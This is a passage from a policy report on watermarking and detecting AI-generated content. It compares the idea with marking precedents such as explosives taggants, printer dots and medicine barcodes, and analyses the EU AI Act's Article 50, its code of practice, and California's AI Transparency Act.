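Governments responded with ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), a treaty under the UN's civil aviation agency. Each member state must prohibit the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives. The manufacturer mixes in one of three listed chemicals that evaporate more readily than the explosive, so a vapour detector can pick them up. The states removed a fourth chemical from the list in 2002, and in 2005 they raised the minimum concentration of DMNB, one of the remaining three, from 0.1% to 1% by mass. Civilian owners had three years to use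 up, mark or destroy existing unmarked stocks, while armed forces and police had fifteen.

Manufacturers pay for the marking chemical, and airports and police forces detect it with their own equipment. Every manufacturer chooses from the same short, published list, so inspectors can detect the chemical without knowing who made the explosive. Most AI watermarks instead use a secret key for each firm. Explosives makers can publish the list because knowing which chemical is present does not help anyone remove it.

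The best evidence on the treaty's effects is Piera Valdés's *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (2025), written for ICAO. He counts 156 member states, including most that make plastic explosives, and credits the treaty with substantially reducing unmarked stocks. But ICAO does not inspect factories or verify that old stocks have been destroyed. The latest figures on national laws date from 2000, when only 50 states had legislation to implement aviation security treaties, and he sees little reason to think this has improved much.

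Terrorists have also moved to homemade explosives, which the treaty does not cover. Several governments wanted to include other explosives in 1991, but the majority preferred a narrow treaty that states would ratify quickly. Airport screening now relies only partly on the marking chemicals. ICAO (2026) put the future of the treaty's technical commission on its Legal Committee's agenda for October.

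The comparison with AI is therefore weakest on copying and on whether the marker survives. Another kilogram of explosive requires another kilogram of ingredients and marker, and the treaty requires manufacturers to spread the marker evenly through the material, so nobody can remove it by cutting off a piece. The comparison is strongest on substitutes, because the treaty made factory-made explosives easier to detect, but the people it was aimed at could get explosives elsewhere.

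### Colour printers and copiers

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one series of Xerox printers and found that it recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time the page was printed. Manufacturers appear to have introduced such dots to reassure governments worried about counterfeit money, rather than because a published law required them. The manufacturers pay for the feature but leave investigators to find and read the dots.

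The evidence that printers' tracking dots help investigators is mostly anecdotal. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked document from the US National Security Agency, and outside experts read the printing date and serial number from dots in the scanned pages. But the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, two days earlier. The FBI said it found her through records showing that only six people had printed the document, and that she had emailed the news site from her work computer.

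The dots survived scanning in that case, so a mark can survive digital copying. A black-and-white photocopy usually removes them, and in 2018 researchers in Dresden released software that hides the pattern by adding more dots. Someone who knows about the dots can also use a black-and-white printer. The dots work best on people who don't know about them, which is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to mark everything and tell the public. Another objection is that they identify a particular machine, and so often its owner. An AI watermark that carried an account number would raise the same objection, but one that identified only the firm would not.

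With banknotes, central banks print the mark on the genuine notes, and many copiers look for it and refuse to make a copy. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified one such mark, a pattern of five small rings that appears on euro notes and many others. A group of central banks also developed detection software, which Adobe and other companies have voluntarily built into their products. The central banks pay to develop the marks and the software, and the companies pay to install the software.

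Counterfeits are rare in Europe, where the European Central Bank reported 18 for every million genuine euro notes in 2024. But holograms, special paper and policing also deter counterfeiters, so the figure does not show how much the copiers contribute to the low rate.

In this precedent the manufacturer of the copying machine carries out the detection, but its machine checks only what a customer puts into it and does not search for forgeries already in circulation. The central banks also control every genuine note and can mark all of them, which no authority can do for human-made pictures. A determined forger can still avoid the detector by using an old scanner or image software that lacks it.

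California will similarly require 3D printer manufacturers to block the printing of gun parts, according to *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). The law exempts existing machines, and its main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts. Gun parts are harder to detect than banknotes because they carry no deliberate mark. The printer has to identify them by shape, and could mistake an ordinary machine part for a gun component. This is more like forensic detection of AI outputs than reading a watermark.

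### Medicines

Since February 2019, most packs of prescription medicine in the EU have had to carry a square barcode with a serial number unique to that pack. The manufacturer prints the code and uploads it to a shared database. A pharmacist dispensing the medicine scans the pack, and the database confirms that the number exists and then cancels it. The law makes manufacturers pay for the database, while pharmacies provide the scanners and staff time.

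A counterfeiter can copy a barcode as easily as a picture, but cancelling each number after its first scan limits what he gains. Suppose he puts the number from one genuine pack on 1,000 fakes, and pharmacists scan all 1,001 packs. The first scan succeeds and cancels the number, so the other 1,000 raise an alert. This check would not work for synthetic content, because people can legitimately look at the same picture a million times. A database of AI outputs could confirm that a firm had made the picture, but repeated queries about the same picture would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

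The barcode on a medicine pack also has a different purpose from a watermark on AI images. It shows that the product is genuine, so honest manufacturers and pharmacists want it to stay intact. A pack without one is suspicious because the law requires it on all packs of that kind. The barcode is more like the signature that some cameras add to genuine photographs. Buyers can still get medicine without a barcode from illegal websites, which never scan anything.

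It is hard to say how many falsified medicines the system has stopped. They were already uncommon in Europe's legal pharmacies, and in the early months most alerts came from mistakes, such as badly configured scanners or numbers that manufacturers had not uploaded. If pharmacists scanned ten million packs a day and 0.05% of scans wrongly raised an alert, they would have 5,000 packs a day to investigate.

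Connecting everyone in the drug supply chain to a tracing system also takes a long time. The United States passed its own drug-tracing law in 2013, with full electronic tracing due by 2023. The Food and Drug Administration then postponed enforcement and gave the smallest pharmacies until November 2026 to comply.

### Firearms

Microstamping is the least successful of these precedents. A laser engraves a tiny code on a pistol's firing pin, and the pin stamps the code on each cartridge case when the gun fires. Police who find a case at a crime scene could use the code to identify the gun and trace its buyer. The manufacturer or an installer provides the pin, buyers would probably pay for it through a higher gun price, and police find and look up the code.

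California passed the first microstamping law in 2007. According to a background paper by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2023), the law required each new model of semiautomatic pistol to stamp cartridge cases in two places, but only once the state had certified that patents did not restrict the technology to one manufacturer. The state certified this in May 2013. Manufacturers then said they could not stamp in two places, and introduced no models that did. In 2020 the legislature reduced the requirement to one place. By April 2023, no microstamping pistol was on the market in California.

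In March 2023 a federal judge blocked California's microstamping requirement in *Boland v. Bonta*, finding that no manufacturer in the world made a gun with this capability, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law Requiring Certain Safety Features for Handguns* (2023). The main legal issue was the right to bear arms, which has no counterpart for AI, but the requirement's effect on the market is relevant. Manufacturers could keep selling models that the state had approved before 2013, and every handgun on the approved list was one of these. *Microstamping/Ballistic Identification in California*, from Giffords, a group that supports gun control, accuses the industry of obstruction. The industry called the technology unreliable and expensive. Either way, being able to sell the old models gave manufacturers a reason to wait.

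California replaced the law later in 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out the new timetable. In July 2025 the department found that engraved firing pins work. If it also finds that the parts or the pistols are commercially available, dealers may not sell a pistol made or delivered to them from 1 January 2028 unless it has microstamping. The department had until 1 July 2026 to fund a licensed producer of the parts. *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights site in August, reported that the state had announced no grants or contracts. If the duty takes effect, it will do so more than 20 years after the first law.

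No one yet knows whether microstamping would help solve crimes. Opponents say that a criminal can remove the code with common hand tools, and that untraceable homemade "ghost guns" would not carry it. A criminal could also leave cartridge cases from someone else's gun at a crime scene, much as a forger could put a firm's watermark on a picture the firm did not make. The new law makes it a crime to disable the code, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

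AI firms would find it harder to argue that marking is impossible, since companies such as Google and OpenAI already do it. Exempting existing products could still give them a reason to delay. The delay would probably be shorter than with pistols, which stay on sale for decades, because AI firms replace their models quickly.

### Who looks, and who pays

These precedents suggest a rule that manufacturers mark their products and fund the system while others do the searching. The precedents support the marking part of this rule more strongly than the funding part.

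| Precedent | Who marks | Who looks | Who pays for the looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives | Manufacturers | Airport screeners and police | Mainly airports and governments |
| Printer dots | Printer manufacturers | Investigators | Governments |
| Banknotes | Central banks | Copiers and image software | Central banks and the companies that install the detector |
| Medicines | Manufacturers | Pharmacists | Manufacturers for the database, pharmacies for scanning |
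| Firearms | Manufacturers, from 2028 at the earliest | Police | Mainly governments |

Only the medicine rules make manufacturers fund a shared system for checking products. Manufacturers of explosives and firearms pay for the mark, and the public pays most of the other costs. Anyone who wants AI firms to fund detectors for everyone else can cite the medicine rules and waste law as precedents, but not a general tradition.

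None of the five requires a manufacturer to search for its products wherever they have gone. Searches happen where the product has to pass through, such as an airport checkpoint or a pharmacy counter, or where police already have a reason to investigate. Similarly, pictures posted to a social network have to pass through an upload system that the network controls, but private messages have no equivalent checkpoint.

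As with signed photographs, a mark is more likely to last when the people handling the product want to keep it. Pharmacists want to keep barcodes, but criminals with microstamped pistols don't want to keep the marks. Many people who share synthetic pictures don't want to deceive anyone and have no reason to remove a mark. A duty to mark could therefore work well for most synthetic content but still fail for much of the harmful content.

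### A detector that the whole industry pays for

The EU's code of practice allows a shared detector, and a waste scheme could be the model for one. AI developers would register with a not-for-profit body, give it access to their detectors and pay its costs. The body would be a central verifier, as Puccetti proposes for text, so a newspaper or school would need to submit a suspicious picture only once. Small developers would not have to run their own public detection service, just as a small kettle company does not need its own recycling plant.

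The body could divide its costs among firms according to how much each generates. It could also charge less to firms whose marks survive screenshots and cropping, just as recyclable products carry lower fees. Without this discount, the scheme would have the same problem as pooled recycling costs, because a firm that invested in a more durable mark would bear the whole expense while its competitors got most of the saving on difficult cases.

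Free-riding would do more damage to a shared detector than it does to waste collection. When a kettle maker doesn't register, the paying members lose money, but its kettles still get recycled because they are as easy to dismantle as any others. A shared detector cannot read a firm's watermark unless that firm supplies its key or detector, however much the other members pay. Open-weight models that people run at home would also remain outside the scheme. As a partial remedy, modelled on Germany's rule for online marketplaces, app stores and cloud companies could refuse generators whose makers have not registered.

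A financial guarantee is also less useful for AI detection when a firm has disappeared. It can pay someone to recycle a bankrupt company's fridges, but it cannot recover a lost watermark key. The scheme would need a copy of each member's detector in safekeeping from the day the product launched, and enough money to keep it running. Old content that was never marked would stay undetectable, whereas people can recognise an old fridge even if it lacks the crossed-out bin symbol.

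Keeping every firm's keys in one place creates a risk that waste schemes do not have. Anyone who stole the keys could remove or forge every member's marks. The body could reduce this risk by sending each query to the firms' own servers, but it would then depend on those servers staying online.

Mistakes are also more serious in detection than in recycling. A recycler who puts a toaster in the wrong pile does little harm, but a pupil may suffer badly if a false alarm leads to an accusation of cheating. Because each added detector brings more false alarms, the scheme would have to set stricter thresholds as it grew, and so would miss more of its members' outputs. The members might not object, particularly if some of their customers prefer undetectable text. Someone other than the firms would therefore have to test the scheme and publish its error rates.

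## The EU rule: outputs must be marked and detectable

The EU's AI Act requires each provider of generative AI to ensure that a detector exists for its own outputs. The EU has not set up a shared detector. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide systems generating synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

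Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, neither of which is binding. On 20 July the European Commission (2026) approved the text of the guidelines as a draft and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers them in 23 languages and describes them as adopted, but gives no adoption date. The date matters little, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the Commission's reading whether or not the guidelines have been formally adopted.

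### The wording, phrase by phrase

The rule applies to *providers*, wherever they are based. A company in Seoul that sells an image generator to customers in Paris has to comply. A company that does not sell in the EU may also have to comply if people use its system's output there, though the European Commission would not apply the rule merely because of a use the company couldn't foresee. A firm that retrains another company's generator and releases it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system.

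The rule covers only audio, image, video and text, but the Commission reads this list broadly and counts virtual reality as video. It also counts a mixture of human and AI work as synthetic. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) produces an email or picture for people, the rule covers that output but not the agent's intermediate reasoning or web requests.

A mark is *machine-readable* if software can find and extract it without human help, so a visible "AI" stamp in the corner of a picture is not enough. The mark concerns how the content was made, and the Commission thinks firms should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This avoids the main objection to the yellow dots on printed pages, which is that they identify a particular printer.

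Outputs must also be *detectable*, so marking alone does not comply. The Commission interprets this to mean that, for every marking technique a firm uses, people who may be exposed to the content must have access to a means of detection that gives results a person can understand. The word alone could be read less strictly, to mean that detection is possible in principle, perhaps only by the firm.

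Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information no later than the time of their "first interaction or exposure". The Commission takes "the information" to mean the detector's result, and "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone wants to verify an item and opens the detector. The provider therefore has no further duty to a viewer who never checks. On an ordinary reading of the article, by contrast, someone who scrolls past the picture of the flooded station should learn at once that it is synthetic.

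This strains the word "exposure" and fits poorly with a later passage in the guidelines, which applies the deadline whenever a person is reasonably likely to encounter the output. But the ordinary reading has worse problems. If providers had to inform every viewer at first sight, deployers' separate duty to label deepfakes would be largely redundant. The app company would also be responsible for what a social network displays, which it cannot control.

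On the Commission's reading, Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their outputs and supply a detector. It does not require them to label outputs where people find them or to search for their outputs, and EU law separately forbids imposing general monitoring obligations on platforms.

### Four tests of quality

The second sentence of Article 50(2) sets four tests, and the app company in the earlier example could fail each in a different way.

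| Test | What marking and detection must achieve together | How the app company could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector to tell the firm's content from other content | The detector returns a score that its users don't understand |
| Reliable | Detection is accurate on unaltered content of every kind the system makes | The detector attributes ordinary photographs to the app |
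| Robust | Detection still works after common changes and deliberate attacks | Cropping the picture removes the mark |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different firms' systems | A newspaper has to guess which app made the picture before it can check |

The European Commission applies the tests to all of a firm's techniques together, so metadata that disappears in a screenshot is acceptable if the picture also has a watermark that survives.

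None of the tests has a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's code, signatories must measure their error rates on their own content and on other material, and demonstrate that the rates are low, but the code sets no maximum. Even a 1% false positive rate made about one in three hits wrong in the earlier example of a million images. Until recognised benchmarks exist, firms test against their own, and they can choose whether to invite independent experts to help. Without a common test, a regulator will find it difficult to say that a particular detector is not good enough.

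The law requires only what is "technically feasible", so a provider does not have to use a method that is still experimental or would not work in its kind of system. One promising study, such as the one on texts of 35 tokens, does not make a method the accepted state of the art. Feasibility is objective, so a start-up cannot call a widely used technique infeasible merely because it lacks the engineers to install it. Providers must also update their solutions as the technology improves.

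The Commission accepts that marking may sometimes cost too much for the small benefit it brings, but it gives only narrow examples. A car's navigation system can use metadata alone if its output cannot leave the car. Providers of some video games and virtual reality applications may leave generated images unmarked if nobody records them, marking is not technically feasible, and the players know that the images are synthetic.

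### Content outside the rule

Source code is exempt, including its comments. So are very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and machine-to-machine messages. A film studio does not have to mark intermediate material that stays inside its production process, but it must mark an AI-generated final output.

Some business uses are exempt too, if they meet three conditions:

1. the output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction;
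2. only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it;
3. nobody intends to share it outside the company, and safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse.

A manufacturer that uses AI to draft repair instructions for its own technicians could meet all three, but not if it published the same instructions for customers.

The Act also exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. A chatbot therefore has to mark an essay if it rewrites it in a different style, but not if it only corrects the grammar.

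The European Commission lists AI translations among the exempt alterations, but requires marks on AI summaries. A provider need not mark a translated novel, even if the system produced every word, because the meaning remains the author's. This is reasonable for a reader who cares about who had the ideas, but much less helpful to a teacher of French, whose pupil could write a composition in English and have a chatbot translate it.

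The editing exemption lets people who write in a second language have their grammar corrected without acquiring a mark that makes their work look machine-made. But firms are still allowed to mark edited text, and some may find it easier to mark everything.

### Suppliers' marks and open weights

Many small providers will never build their own watermark. A company that builds an app on another company's model can use the model builder's watermark or buy a watermark and detector from a specialist. Under the European Commission's code, it can also rely on the supplier's test results, though it remains responsible for compliance. If the model builder shut down its detector, the app company would have to find another, so it would be wise to secure access to the detector by contract.

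Responsibility is less certain for open-weight models, because the rule does not cover open-source components. A developer can therefore avoid the duty in Article 50(2) by publishing only an image model's weights and leaving others to build the interface. If it publishes the same model inside a downloadable image generator, it has released a system and must mark the outputs, even if the program is free.

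The most capable general-purpose models are a partial exception. Their providers must reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and the European Commission suggests that marking built into the model may, where appropriate, be one way to do so. This could extend to open-weight models, but it does not require all of them to carry a mark.

The code also makes some allowances for open-source signatories. Other signatories must prohibit users, in their terms or documentation, from deliberately removing metadata, while open-source signatories need only recommend in their documentation that users keep it. The code also relaxes the requirement for secure keys when a program that runs on someone's own computer can't keep a signing key secret. These concessions are probably unavoidable, but they make the mark on an open-source output easier to remove and its signature less trustworthy.

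### What the code of practice adds

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, and more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments took part. One of the experts, Dino Pedreschi, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's rules for providers. He had helped lead the 2023 call for compulsory detectors.

The European Commission's code normally requires signatories to apply two layers of marks, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. It requires both because no single technique currently passes all four tests. A firm can use one technique instead if it can prove that it performs at least as well as the two layers. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long. The drafters expect that threshold to fall.

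Logging is optional, and a log alone is not sufficient. Signatories that keep one must limit it to outputs, give users control over what it stores, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. The code contains no general commitment to store prompts, although the Global Partnership on AI group saw access to prompts as the special advantage of the firm whose system generated the content. Firms may choose to report what proportion of an item their system generated.

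Signatories can provide detection as software, as an online service, or as a published specification from which anyone can build a detector. Detection must be free, except that a provider may charge a reasonable fee for an unusually large number of requests if its system has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run. Authorities, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations never pay this fee. California's law also requires a free tool, but it applies only to larger providers.

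If the public may see a system's outputs, the public must generally have access to its detector. But because text watermarks are less reliable, a firm may limit text detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, including journalists and educational organisations. A school could check a suspicious essay, but a shopper might have no way to check a long product review. The restriction protects people from false accusations by amateurs, but it also leaves most readers without help in checking text, where AI fakes have become harder to spot, according to the review of trials described by Tech Policy Press.

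Firms must delete anything people upload to a detector as soon as the check ends. On request, they must supply a digitally signed report containing the time and a hash of the item, so a newspaper could later prove what result it received. Firms may also offer forensic detection for outputs that have lost their marks, and may limit access to its results as they may for text.

The interoperability requirement is the most ambitious part of the code. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of four ways to make their watermark detectors work with others:

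1. a standard access method, which lets a checking service send a query to the right detector and interpret the answer;
2. a signpost in the content, which anyone can read and which indicates the detector to use;
3. a shared detector, run by a consortium that other signatories can join;
4. another arrangement that works comparably well.

A signpost would also avoid the extra false alarms from running every firm's detector on every image, because each image would go to only one detector. But someone who wants to hide an image's origin could try to remove the signpost, and the platform would then have to run every detector. The shared detector is close to the industry scheme described in the last section, but no independent body would test it.

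Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that earlier drafts were stricter in some respects. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, which remains in the final version only as the signpost option. The drafters also softened the provisions on marking at the model level and added the fee exception for small providers, but they strengthened the duty to make detectors interoperable. That seems a sensible exchange, since being able to find the right detector helps a fact-checker more than any particular kind of watermark.

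### Dates, fines and enforcement

The marking rule was due to apply to every generative system on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market four more months. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
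|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking and detection for new systems, and deployers' duty to label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking and detection for systems on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' commitment to make watermark detectors interoperable |

The rule has covered older systems for only a few days. Providers do not have to mark outputs generated before 2 August, and the older systems could lawfully produce unmarked content until December. That material will stay in circulation unmarked, however well providers now comply.

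On 2 December, the EU also began banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider can breach the ban without intending to produce such material if its system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark outputs. The EU has therefore addressed the kind of harm alleged in the Grok cases with a ban instead of relying on marks.

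The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, along with rules on product safety. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It would supervise OpenAI's marking of ChatGPT's outputs, while a national authority would supervise an app company that licenses its model from another company. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to AI systems and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also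 impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply with its orders. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities.

### Who has signed

The code is voluntary, and the European Commission maintains that it adds no obligations to the Act. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note from a Portuguese law firm, reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July and that the European AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that do. But signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

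Companies that have not signed the code must show that their own methods satisfy the Act. The European Commission expects them to compare those methods with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

On 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers and 219 to the section for deployers. There were 266 organisations in all, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as many small firms and a few less obvious organisations, such as Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona.

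The list of providers does not include Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, or the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These companies may still mark their outputs. Apple and ElevenLabs are among Google's partners on SynthID, and Adobe has been prominent in developing C2PA. But the missing companies have not committed to the February 2027 deadline, so a fact-checker may still have to approach some of them separately. The missing image generators matter more than the total of 103 suggests, because a popular one may produce more pictures than dozens of small signatories combined.

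### Deployers label, and platforms are encouraged to help

Article 50(4) requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, even if they did not intend to deceive anyone. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, so a picture of a flood in an invented station would count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

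An advertising agency that publishes the station picture cannot rely on the provider's invisible watermark. It must add a label that people notice without using a tool. "First exposure" has its ordinary meaning here. For evidently satirical or artistic work, the agency can disclose the deepfake more discreetly, so that the label doesn't spoil the work.

For text, the duty to label applies only to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is needed if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has checked it, but the chatbot's provider must still watermark the text.

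The deployer's duty is the closest the EU comes to requiring labels where people find outputs. The Commission expects deployers with complex distribution chains to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to keep the label visible to their foreseeable audience. It does not expect them to track an image indefinitely.

A social network that only carries the picture has no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. The Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and prominent labels on deepfakes are among the measures they may choose. A company that signs the code as a provider and also runs a social network is only encouraged to preserve metadata there. Meta has therefore committed to marking what its AI generates, but not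 to preserving or displaying the marks on Instagram.

### Criticisms and replies

The most prominent complaint since August has been that watermarks make AI writing worse. Anthropic faced this criticism after announcing that future Claude models would watermark their text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the dispute. Some critics argue that a watermark reduces quality by definition because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the group that wrote the code's provider section, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts for that reason. Pedreschi agrees, and Anthropic reports no practical effect on quality.

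These replies come from people with a stake in the rule, but the critics' argument still fails, because the definition of a watermark does not imply a loss of quality. Some watermarks only replace the model's usual random choice of words with one that depends on a secret key, and leave each word as likely as before on average. Others, including the favoured-half scheme described earlier, make some words more likely, and a strong version could harm the model's writing. Each watermark therefore has to be tested to find out whether it reduces quality.

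A more serious objection is that the rule requires a mark that machines can detect but people may never see. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". It argues that a provider can comply fully even if a friend who receives an AI-generated picture in a group chat learns nothing from its mark. The Commission's reading of "first exposure" makes this lawful.

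The provider can fairly answer that it cannot control a group chat and that deployers have a separate duty to label. This does not help the friend, because a private person who shares a deepfake has no duty to label it. A visible notice would have to come from the messaging service or the platform. Uuk's newsletter also quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who expects providers to have to work with platforms to display the marks. He points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. If so, platforms that earn money from engagement have a reason to ignore the Commission's encouragement.

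Fact-checkers also complain that they have had to upload images by hand to each AI company's own detection tool, according to *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. CEPIC welcomes the code's commitment to supply detectors, because outside developers could use them to build automatic checks that work even after someone has stripped the metadata. Those checks would still miss pictures from companies that have neither signed the code nor opened their detectors.

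## California's rule: a free tool to check a firm's own outputs

The EU's AI Act requires outputs to be "detectable" but leaves the details of the detector to non-binding documents. California's AI Transparency Act puts those details in the statute. It requires a firm to offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether the firm's system made a particular image, video or sound recording.

The legislature has amended the law three times. SB 942 (2024) created the duties to mark outputs and supply a tool, and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853 (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking rule also took effect, and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote the duties of firms that generate outputs. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026 and it took effect immediately, so the 2024 rules were in force for two months.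 AB 2713, signed the same day, revised only the platforms' duties.

### What each version required of the tool

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) analyses the first version of SB 942 that lawmakers debated. That version would have also required a detector for text, a visible label on outputs, and a state website linking to every firm's detector. The legislature dropped the text detector and the website, and made the label optional for users. The website would have helped fact-checkers find each detector, which is still difficult in the EU.

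The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) did not amend the section on the tool, so only two versions of the rule have been in force. Most of the practical requirements carried over from the first version to the second, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | SB 942, from 2 August 2026 | SB 1000, from 30 September 2026 |
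|---|---|---|
| Name | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool |
| Who must offer it | Makers of systems with over a million monthly visitors or users | Makers of any system publicly accessible in California |
| What users can check | Whether the firm's system created or altered an image, video or audio | The same, except for minor modifications |
| What it reports | Provenance data about the system, but no personal provenance data | Provenance data about the system, and personal information only with consent |
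| Access | Free and public, by upload or link, and usable from other software | The same, but the firm may also limit access to prevent malicious use |
| Who can run it | The firm | The firm, or a third party whose tool complies |

California's fixed list of "minor modifications" includes cropping, resizing, colour changes and file conversion. If a firm's AI only crops a real photograph, the firm need not mark the result. A list is easier to apply than the EU's test of whether an edit changes the meaning, but it can be stricter. For example, California's list omits the removal of dust spots, which the European Commission exempts.

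### From detection to verification

The legislature's analyses list the tool's new name among the changes but give no separate reason for it. In a statement reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued more generally that the 2024 law did not accurately describe the leading ways of embedding provenance, and that some marks could not yet withstand compression or forgery. The legislature also found that the law should be neutral between technologies and encourage common standards. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a supporter, described the change as a move from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". The new name, "disclosure verification tool", sounds like software that reads a mark rather than a "detection tool" that can judge any picture.

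In 2024 the campaign group Oakland Privacy warned that AI detectors were unreliable, and that one had rated parts of the US Constitution as probably AI-generated. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that each firm only has to recognise its own outputs, using its marks or a log.

It is less clear whether the tool must recognise an output that has lost its mark. The tool has to let users "assess whether" the firm's system created or altered the content, and SB 1000 does not limit this to content that still carries a mark. A prosecutor could argue that a tool does not meet this requirement if it finds nothing in a screenshot of a picture the firm's system made.

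The better reading is that the tool only has to read marks. SB 1000 lets a firm send users to another company's tool if it complies with the section and can read the firm's marks. Another company would not normally have the firm's logs, so this option would make little sense if the tool had to recognise unmarked outputs. The law also sets no minimum accuracy for the tool and does not mention logs or forensic detection.

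If a mark disappears too easily, the firm is more likely to have breached its separate duty to mark. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible. It must also convey the firm's name, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. That may be too much information for a watermark, so the mark can be a link to a permanent web page. The Assembly committee noted in its 2024 analysis that a short link could repeat many times across a picture and so survive cropping.

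Signed metadata does less well, since any edit invalidates the signature. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document events on video, therefore proposed to Becker that a firm's own system should write a new mark referring back to the old one whenever it crops or converts a marked file. The legislature did not adopt this, so it remains unclear what the woman's design app must do if its crop button breaks the metadata on her picture of the flooded station.

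### Small firms, text and visible labels

Industry groups including TechNet, NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 942 in 2024. By June 2026, TechNet was offering to support SB 1000 if lawmakers amended it further, and no group had registered opposition to the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

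SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users. Becker argued that marking is cheap compared with developing a model. The Senate's analysis adds that people who download and modify open-source systems should have obligations too. Becker's argument is weaker for them, because they did not develop the model and may have almost no budget. A student who puts a modified image generator on a public website now appears to be covered. Because third-party tools are allowed, she can rely on the original developer's tool if it reads her system's marks.

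TechNet wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses, because the provider does not know what its customers generate. But a firm can mark an output without knowing what it depicts, so this is a poor reason to exempt it from marking. The legislature did not add the exemption. It also removed films, television and streaming that users do not generate from an existing exemption, leaving only video games.

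The act has never covered text. In 2024 the Assembly committee justified this by saying that marking text was not yet feasible at scale, and SB 1000 kept the exclusion even though the EU was by then requiring marks in text. The European and Californian rules therefore differ on text, although in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's provider section described them as aligned. The act gives a teacher in Sacramento no right to a tool that checks essays, although she may benefit from one that a firm builds for Europe.

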